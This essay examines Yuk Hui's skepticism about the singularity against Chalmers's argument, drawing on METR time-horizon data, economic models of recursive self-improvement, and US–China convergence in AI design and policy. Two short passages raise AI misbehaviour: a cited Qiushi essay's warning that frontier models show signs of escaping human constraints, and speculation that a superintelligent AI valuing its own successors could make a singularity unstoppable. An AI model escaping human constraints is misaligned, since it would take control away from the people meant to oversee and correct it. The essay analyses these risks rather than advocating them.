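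Economists have since drawn a similar distinction. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones belong to the feedback loop, so AI could get better at improving algorithms at an accelerating rate while hospitals and courts changed slowly. The economists think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, because the acceleration would be concentrated in work that a computer can check. Someone who thinks intelligence is plural therefore has good reason to expect an intelligence explosion to be uneven, but no reason yet to think it won't happen.

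### Human-level machines and the "myth" of 2023

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Both arguments could fail if the mind depended on something nonphysical that nobody could reproduce, but Chalmers finds little evidence for this.

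He also measures intelligence by behavior alone, so he can set aside Searle's Chinese room and Hui's case that a machine cannot be moral. A system could pass every behavioral test without being conscious or giving itself a law.

Hui's June 2023 remark that the singularity "remains a myth" bears on this premise, or at least on its timing. The remark was still literally true in late 2026, because no singularity had happened. But Hui also thought it misleading and harmful to present the singularity as the near future, and events since his remark have made that view much harder to maintain.

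The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software and research tasks, runs AI models on the tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to each model's chance of success. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set.

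The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It estimates that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from the month of Hui's essay, it doubled between nine and ten times by November 2026. Counting back from a working week gives a horizon of about three minutes for the models of mid-2023.

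The exact figures are less certain than the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The early increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than the later one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

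ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The "week" might be about two working days, or more than two weeks.

### The record of the forecasters

Hui was not the only one to expect too little of AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR describes a forecast she made on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. She expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one in five chance of more than 40. A model released in February already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66), and in early March she called her forecasts much too conservative. By November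 the best models had reached roughly the top of her range.

Cotra had taken the trend into account. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her guess to 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up. She had underestimated AI before, as the "again" in her title indicates. She also warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and the whole set had become nearly too easy to measure the best models.

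This bears on the suspicion that people predict the singularity because they long for an end of history. If they did, their forecasts should come true late or not at all, but what Cotra forecast happened sooner than she expected. However, hers is a single forecast that covered one year and only software tasks. A forecaster who underestimates next year's benchmark results can still expect an explosion too soon.

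The older and bolder predictions did worse. Good's guess failed. Chalmers also lists Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040.

People still disagree widely about the intelligence explosion itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 that asked whether growth in effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. Experts gave this a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave it 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His estimate concerns a different event from the survey's, so the two do not contradict each other.

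### Machines that do AI research

Chalmers supports the extension premise by asking how people would make AI, since some methods cannot be improved much. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they cannot refine that method until it yields geniuses. Simulating a brain more exactly would only reproduce the same brain. But engineers can improve on machine learning, the method behind today's systems, by changing the algorithm or training for longer. An opponent of this premise would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie at or near the limit of what anyone can build.

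Hui doesn't hold this view. He has written that AI virtually has no limit, and he thinks a body would limit machines. So he is closer to Chalmers than to Dreyfus on the extension premise.

Hui offers more on whether machines can do the research that extends them, drawing on Kant's distinction between applying a rule and finding one. Evidence from 2026 fits that distinction rather closely. Machines did best where a researcher could specify in advance what counted as success. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the tests of AI research skills that Anthropic and OpenAI published for recent models. On optimization problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable score, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for the task. But they solved few of the complex debugging problems, so a clear measure of success was not enough by itself.

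METR's November update included tasks without such a measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledged the same gap in its own data. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which companies train models by rewarding successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take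 much more work.

The tests that METR's staff rejected illustrate the Kantian view of judgment well, because designing a useful test means deciding what is worth testing, and no rule settles that. But Hui would need the gap between human and machine judgment to last, and nothing in his account implies that it will. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of human and machine decisions about what to do next in AI research. The company's Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers half the time, and the model of April 2026 beat them 64 percent of the time. Machine judgment of this kind is improving too, though more slowly than coding.

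An intelligence explosion also might not require machines to choose the questions. People could keep choosing them while machines did everything else, and progress would speed up until the choosing took up most of the time.

### Returns to research effort

Chalmers thinks amplification is the most promising premise to dispute. It depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 percent above where it started. With a steady gain of 10 percent per generation, it would reach a hundred times the starting level in 49 generations.

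Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat cleverer than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example is weak because many easy discoveries had yet to be made in Turing's time. Someone just as clever today might make a small improvement to a chip.

Economists have a model that includes this difficulty. Let A be the level of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

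growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the software improves.

As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice the research effort, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

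Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 84 percent as long as the last. If the first takes six months, software becomes a thousand times better in about two and a half years. The formula reaches infinity after a little over three years, though physical limits would stop the growth before then. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last, so a thousandfold improvement takes seven years.

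Good was therefore wrong to write "unquestionably", as Cunningham and colleagues point out. A machine that designs better machines produces an explosion only if it gets better at research faster than research gets harder. AI can also speed up research without causing an explosion. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, progress would be fast but steady, whereas an explosion requires each improvement to raise the pace again.

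### Estimates of r

When software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for Forethought, collects such estimates. The most relevant is for image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of people who published in the field and estimated r at 1.4.

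Eth and Davidson then raised the estimates, which had left out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities. They thought that including each might double r, and settled on a best guess of about 1 to 4. Their reasons are sensible, but both adjustments raise r and neither is based on much measurement.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticizes the model for treating research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace any star researcher. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves,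 the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
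| Efficiency of AI on a fixed task | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still requires people. The resulting return is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22), well above the threshold, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from the past. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

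Cunningham and colleagues took a different approach to the threshold, asking how much more research a company gets done for each extra point on an index of AI capability. On their rough figures, a self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15 percent more per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points, which works out at 9 percent per point. The true figure was probably lower, because people tend to overrate such gains. But the gain per point may also have risen recently. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger.

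The threshold matters less in practice than the mathematics suggests. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI has taken over AI research, the first doubling takes a month and r is only 0.7. Assuming no loss from duplicated work, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. They call this a fizzle, but it would still feel like rapid change to a government or a school.

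### Whether computing power would run short

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If the chips are fixed, a million brilliant machines might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution. Suppose research effort depends on experimental computing power K and labour L as follows:

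R = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

With an elasticity of 0.5, R is 1 when K and L are both 1. Raising labour (L) to 100 brings R only to 1.98, and no amount of labour can bring it above 2. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase in labour would raise R about thirtyfold. A shortage of chips eventually stops a software-only explosion in all but implausible cases if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

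Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to chips. Their estimate of 2.58 would mean that chips are not a bottleneck.

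Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A company can learn about its best models only from experiments nearly as large as those models, and the models keep growing. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that people and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

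The data cannot show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments. If the ratio had stayed constant, its size would not affect the results, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

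Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. That works if small experiments are informative. If experiments have to keep up with the largest models, better algorithms help both equally, and the number of useful experiments stays the same. The reply therefore depends largely on how well researchers can predict a large model's behavior from a small one. A machine that kept getting better at such predictions would be less limited by computing power. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite work showing that past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scale, which is some evidence against the reply. Tadepalli's 49 percent figure reflects none of this, because the model behind it leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require.

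The amplification premise depends on λ, β and the elasticity, and neither Hui's history of technology nor his account of recursion helps estimate them. He comes closest to addressing them when he doubts that more data alone makes a machine know more. Data could become a bottleneck, but he gives no reason to think it will soon.

The technodiversity Hui wants could even make an intelligence explosion more likely. Economists expect discoveries to get harder partly because everyone searches in the same places. If technodiversity led researchers in different traditions to new kinds of learning machine, some easy discoveries might become available again, which would lower β and raise r.

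Hui could at least claim that the economists have confirmed a general suspicion of his. Earlier models described AI by a single number, and the answer changed when Tadepalli and Cunningham's group split that number into parts. But the group found this by building models and looking for data, without using cosmotechnics.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

Hui's critique is strongest against people who drop Chalmers's condition, "absent defeaters," from the claim that "there will be superintelligence." Without that condition, the claim rules out people deciding not to build superintelligence. Vinge dropped the condition when he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, and Kurzweil did so when he called it the destiny of the universe. Hui's 2017 point, that a superintelligence can be possible without being destined, is the right reply to both.

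This point does not rebut Chalmers, who agrees with it. He thinks that if an explosion fails to happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines did not want it or prevented it. Eth and Davidson also leave room for choice. They imagine governments slowing AI down when progress seems too fast and easing restrictions when it seems too slow, much as many countries tightened and loosened Covid lockdowns, so that growth hovers around a steady rate. Resistance has already had some effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

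However, Hui could fairly object to the word "defeater". It puts a public decision not to build a machine in the same category as a nuclear war, as an interruption to the normal course of events. But an intelligence explosion can happen only if companies raise the money, buy the chips and hire the staff, and governments let them. The argument would be just as valid if it said that superintelligence will come provided enough people keep working towards it, and superintelligence would then sound much less inevitable.

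Hui's history also helps explain why people might not use the choice they have. When Chalmers discussed a possible ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Hui would recognize this as the thinking of people who see every country as ahead or behind on a single line of development.

Chalmers raises a possibility that Hui does not discuss, which is that machines could decide whether to keep creating more intelligent machines. If the first AI+ strongly valued creating greater AI+, Chalmers thinks a singularity might well be inevitable from then on, but if other AI+ systems existed before one with that value, they might be able to restrain it. What people could still choose would then depend on the values and number of the machines they had already built, and they would have to use the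 freedom that Hui defends before machines were making that decision.

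## The US–China AI race and the claim that there is only one line of technology

Chalmers's audience at West Point worried that a foreign power would build superintelligence first, but did not name one. Americans who argue against slowing AI development now usually name China. Hui thinks that if China won the race, it would take the lead in monotechnology without changing what monotechnology is.

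If Hui is right, Chinese and American AI should be much alike. They are, but the resemblance could have more than one cause, and the cause affects whether anyone could build a different kind of AI.

### A new leader on the same line

In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui quoted Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He called for a new politics that would not repeat the old geopolitics with China or Russia in America's place. In his 2017 interview with Lovink, *Philosophy of Technology in China*, he said that China "is on the same technological time-axis as the West". A country that tries to overtake another accepts the other's measure of who is ahead. In 2019, Hui described the East's lead in digital innovation as "the continuation of the Enlightenment".

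Hui leaves out that Putin, who was speaking to schoolchildren, also said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. Russia has not come close to leading. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is better evidence of a race. The government published it in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

Hui asked in 2019 who could escape this competition. A simple game shows why escape is hard. Suppose the United States and China can each race or go slowly. If both go slowly, each gets an outcome it values at 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had gone slowly. Any two rivals who valued a lead this much would be in the same position, whatever their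 history, much as Vinge thought.

But the numbers depend on what governments believe. If both thought that a rushed superintelligence might escape everyone's control, racing alone might be worth only 2.5 and racing together 1.5. Each would then go slowly if it trusted the other to do the same, and race only if it expected the other to. Hui's emphasis on history is more persuasive in this case, because a country's past affects how much it fears falling behind and whom it trusts.

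### Bergson's Germany

In the July 2026 interview that Erasmus University Rotterdam summarized, Hui compared the AI race to Germany before the First World War. The French philosopher Henri Bergson said in a 1914 address that Germany had turned from a land of poetry into a land of machines without maturing inwardly, and that this growth had ended in war. Hui saw the same hubris in 2017, when Silicon Valley and China accelerated their AI plans.

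Hui explains Bergson's reasoning in *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024). Bergson regarded tools as artificial organs. In less than fifty years, industry had given people more of them than they had made over the previous thousands of years, so the human body had in effect become enormous while the soul stayed the same size. Bergson thought wars came from this disproportion. He had hoped people would put matter in the service of spirit, but feared they were making spirit mechanical. In 1932 he wrote that humanity needed new reserves of "moral energy".

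This is a weak explanation of 1914. Britain had industrialized before Germany, so machines alone cannot explain why Germany went to war. Bergson was also speaking in the first winter of the war, to a French audience that needed little persuading that Germany was at fault. His 1932 version suits Hui better because it concerns industrial civilization in general. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison compared a rising China with the Germany that had challenged Britain, whereas Hui compares both China and the United States with Germany.

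Hui also cites Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that learning machines work so much faster than people that the two would not work together without serious difficulty. This form of Bergson's worry is more useful because it concerns time, which people can measure. A government could ask, for instance, whether inspectors can finish testing one AI model before a company uses it to build the next.

### One design in two countries

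The leading American companies keep the designs of their best models secret, so a comparison has to rely on models with published designs. The table lists five from 2025 and early 2026. All are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer can draw on any earlier part of a text when it processes the next piece. All five are also "mixtures of experts", in which much of the network is split into sub-networks. A router picks a few of these for each token, or piece of text, so the model can store a great deal without using all its parameters every time.

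| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Used per token | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Nvidia H800 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei, China | May 2025 | 718 billion | 39 billion | Huawei Ascend |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Nvidia H100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | January 2026 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | Nvidia H800 |
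| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, US | January 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | Nvidia B300 |

Each model uses between 3 and 6 percent of its parameters for a given token. The developers also trained them in broadly similar ways. A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and later training turns it into an assistant. Reinforcement learning often follows. In DeepSeek's version, the model answers one problem several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

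advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right one more likely.

American researchers soon adopted this method. Ideas also moved from the United States to China. Keller Jordan and other American researchers introduced a training algorithm called Muon in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for its trillion-parameter models, and Arcee then used Muon for Trinity Large.

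Hui is largely right that the US and China are following one line of technology, at least judging by published models. But it is harder to call that line Western when Chinese engineers design part of it and Americans copy their work.

The United States and China want different things from AI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Douthat (2026) in *Why China Isn't Worried A.I. Will Replace Its Workers* that the United States is the country focused on artificial general intelligence. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen argues that American talk of a race obscures what the countries are contesting. He thinks the spread of AI through the economy may matter more than having the best model. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

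A country with this aim can manage with models some months behind the best and has less reason to hurry toward superintelligence. That is a real difference in direction, though it would not satisfy Hui, who told Noema that better Chinese algorithms would still belong to a mono-technological culture. His standard may be too strict, because what people want a machine for affects which machine they build next.

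### Wheels and spoons

In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui gives his own account of why technologies converge, drawing on André Leroi-Gourhan's distinction between a technical tendency and a technical fact. A tendency can appear anywhere because it follows from how nature works; no civilization, for example, has made square wheels. A technical fact results when a tendency meets a particular place and its customs. A Japanese spoon, for example, may have a hollow shaped like a shell because people once tied shells to handles. Hui adds that a people's cosmology also affects technical facts, and that since modernity the universal tendency has overridden the local one.

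Chinese and American engineers may both use the transformer because it works better than anything else they could have built, or because of where the industry started and what equipment it had.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly. Engineers later repurposed graphics chips developed largely for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

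Hooker feared that the same thing was happening again. Today's chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so researchers prefer ideas that use this operation. Ideas that need other operations run slowly and look worse than they are. Few people will pay for a new chip to test such an idea, because designing one takes years and tens of millions of dollars.

Hooker's history supports Hui by showing that the winning technology need not have been the best one. But the obstacle she describes is the price of chips, not a forgotten cosmology. Her history also ends with neural networks succeeding once they had suitable hardware, which suggests that bad luck only delayed them, though by decades.

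The close resemblance between the models in the table also does not settle whether there is only one line of technology. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately, which is good evidence that the design works. A resemblance that comes from a shared source, such as a family resemblance between sisters, is not evidence of this kind. The resemblance between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models is more like that between sisters, because the companies' engineers read the same papers and learned on the same chips.

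The Chinese company MiniMax provides better evidence, because it left the standard design and later returned to it. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, mostly used linear attention. Ordinary, or full, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so doubling the length only doubles the work. Four months after M1, MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model. Its engineers said that linear attention had done worse on complicated reasoning at large scale and that its software was much less mature. M2 is therefore evidence for both explanations, and MiniMax could not easily separate them.

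Huawei had the best opportunity to do something different, because American export controls pushed it to develop its own chips. It built chips around fast matrix multiplication and trained a mixture-of-experts model on them. That could mean the design is good. But Huawei also needed to sell chips to customers who already had transformers to run. A hardware lottery keeps favoring the same architecture in this way, because new chips are designed for the models already in use.

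Each explanation is probably true of a different part of the technology. Learning from large amounts of data with large amounts of computing has succeeded in language, vision, Go and biology, with several kinds of network, so it looks universal, like the wheel. The transformer looks more local, like the spoon. Engineers in both countries already combine it with methods that need less computing, and they might have settled on another design if their chips had been different. Hui needs the broader method to be local as well, and there is little evidence that it is.

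### A crow, a spiking network and a robot arm

Zhu Songchun's programme in Beijing comes closest to what Hui asks for. Zhu studied at Harvard and was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he returned to China in 2020 to lead the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He compares language models to parrots, which repeat what they have heard many times, and would rather build AI that is more like a crow. Without being given millions of examples, crows in some cities have learned to drop nuts on the road for cars to crack, and to wait for the traffic to stop before collecting them.

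Zhu calls this "small data, big task". He wants machines to understand physical causes and other minds, and to have values from which they can generate their own goals. He describes this as giving machines a heart, adapting a phrase from the eleventh-century Confucian thinker Zhang Zai, who wanted to establish a heart for heaven and earth. A laboratory is connecting an old Chinese picture of the moral cosmos to a machine, which is nearly Hui's definition of cosmotechnics.

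The results are modest. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl who tidies her virtual home without instructions, for example by wiping up spilled milk. Its researchers compared her abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old child. In a 2022 experiment in *Science Robotics*, Zhu and his colleagues had people direct a team of robot scouts in a computer game without stating their priorities, such as speed or safety. The robots proposed plans, explained them and inferred those priorities from which plans the people accepted. The method is a promising way to learn values from little data, but neither project has demonstrated abilities comparable to those of language models in programming or mathematics.

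The programme also has roots in the United States, where Zhu developed his statistical methods. In 2020 he made a similar case for common sense over big data in a paper with Joshua Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zhu wants China to reach general AI first, though by a different method, and has urged it to give the technology the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites.

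Brain-inspired models depart from the usual design in another way. In SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025, artificial neurons send signals only when they are active enough, as neurons in a brain do. The researchers trained it on chips from the Chinese company MetaX. They reported that the smaller of their two models started answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster than a standard model, and that training took less than 2 percent of the usual data. But they had started from Qwen2.5, a transformer that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the new model kept roughly 90 percent of Qwen2.5's performance. SpikingBrain is therefore a more efficient descendant of the dominant line of technology and could not have got this far without it.

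A world model learns to predict what will happen in an environment, so that a machine can simulate actions before taking them. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. Controlling a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory, it succeeded in picking up and placing new objects 65 to 80 percent of the time. Yann LeCun, who led this line of research at Meta, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence and left to found a company devoted to world models. But V-JEPA 2 still uses transformers and runs on graphics chips, as language models do.

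These projects show that the field is less uniform than the table suggests. They also show that leaving the main line completely is hard, since an alternative usually depends on that line for its chips, data or starting model.

### Another road to the same place

Superintelligence is defined by what a machine can do, so a different technical approach would avoid it only if that approach didn't produce those abilities. Zhu and LeCun both intend their approaches to produce them. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end and world models will succeed. If either of them is right, technical diversity would provide another way to reach superintelligence if the first failed.

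A second kind of AI technology could also be harder to restrict. Governments can restrict today's AI partly because training the best models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. That control would not work on a system that learned from little data on ordinary hardware.

Changing an AI's purpose may matter more than changing its architecture. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. It might become superhuman at answering questions without acting on the answers. People could still misuse it or build an agent around it, but it fits Hui's idea of acceleration as a change of direction. Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking* describes Hui's technodiversity as including new ways of dealing with technology based on different purposes. By that description,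 Scientist AI would be an example of technodiversity even if it used the same chips as other AI systems and did not draw on Daoism.

### What belief pays for

Vaccari's suggestion that the singularity is a self-fulfilling prophecy is easier to accept if belief affects spending, and technology executives have provided some evidence that it does. In 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly toward superintelligence was the bigger risk. An executive who reasons this way will keep building even when the expected revenue looks doubtful.

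The race with China has a similar effect in politics. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell him that America must win "the AI War". Marc Andreessen had used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Both men had a financial stake in the industry they wanted the government to support.

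China offers a rough comparison. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon planned to invest about $100 billion that year. American companies may spend more because they expect more from general AI, but Chinese companies also had less money and could not freely buy the best chips. Alibaba's chief executive has also called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Belief in general AI probably explains some of the size and timing of the investment, but not all of it, since millions of customers pay for AI that already works.

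### Slowing a rival

The United States has shown that a government can affect the pace of AI, at least in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips located in other countries. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

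If a licensing office can double the time between AI models, the pace of progress is not a law of nature. This counts against Kurzweil's view more than Hui's, because Hui never thought the pace was a law. The licensing rule also supports Hui's view that power shapes the line of technology, because one country can decide who gets the hardware that the dominant design requires.

It is less clear that pressure of this kind will produce a different technology, since trying to keep a country behind gives it more reason to catch up. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier American controls. In response, DeepSeek's engineers rewrote how the chips exchanged data and trained the same type of model more efficiently. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a Guancha.cn interview with a scholar at Fudan University, discusses how China can achieve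 an AI breakthrough despite a decade of restrictions.

### A warning in Beijing

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

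Hui could point out that the party's theorists had borrowed I. J. Good's vocabulary, as one would expect if China had joined the West's timeline. But this makes it harder to treat fear of superintelligence as a leftover of Christian end-times belief. A Marxist-Leninist party that does not believe in the Last Judgement can reach a similar conclusion from the behaviour of the same machines, and the fear may have spread with the technology because the technology is dangerous.

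The essay also matters for the game described earlier. If leaders in both countries think that a rushed superintelligence could destroy the winner too, each has a reason to go slowly provided the other does. One essay does not show that China's leaders believe this, and a government can warn of a danger while still racing to build the technology. But the essay does make an agreement to slow down easier to imagine than it was when Putin spoke in 2017.

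### Six weeks, or three days

American AI companies began to discuss the pace of AI development openly in 2026. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to slow down so that work on safety could keep up. Bergson had similarly argued that technology had enlarged the human body and that the soul needed to grow to match it.

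According to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, though Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had dissented. Parekh adds that in June the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. So both companies and governments had more control than talk of destiny would suggest.

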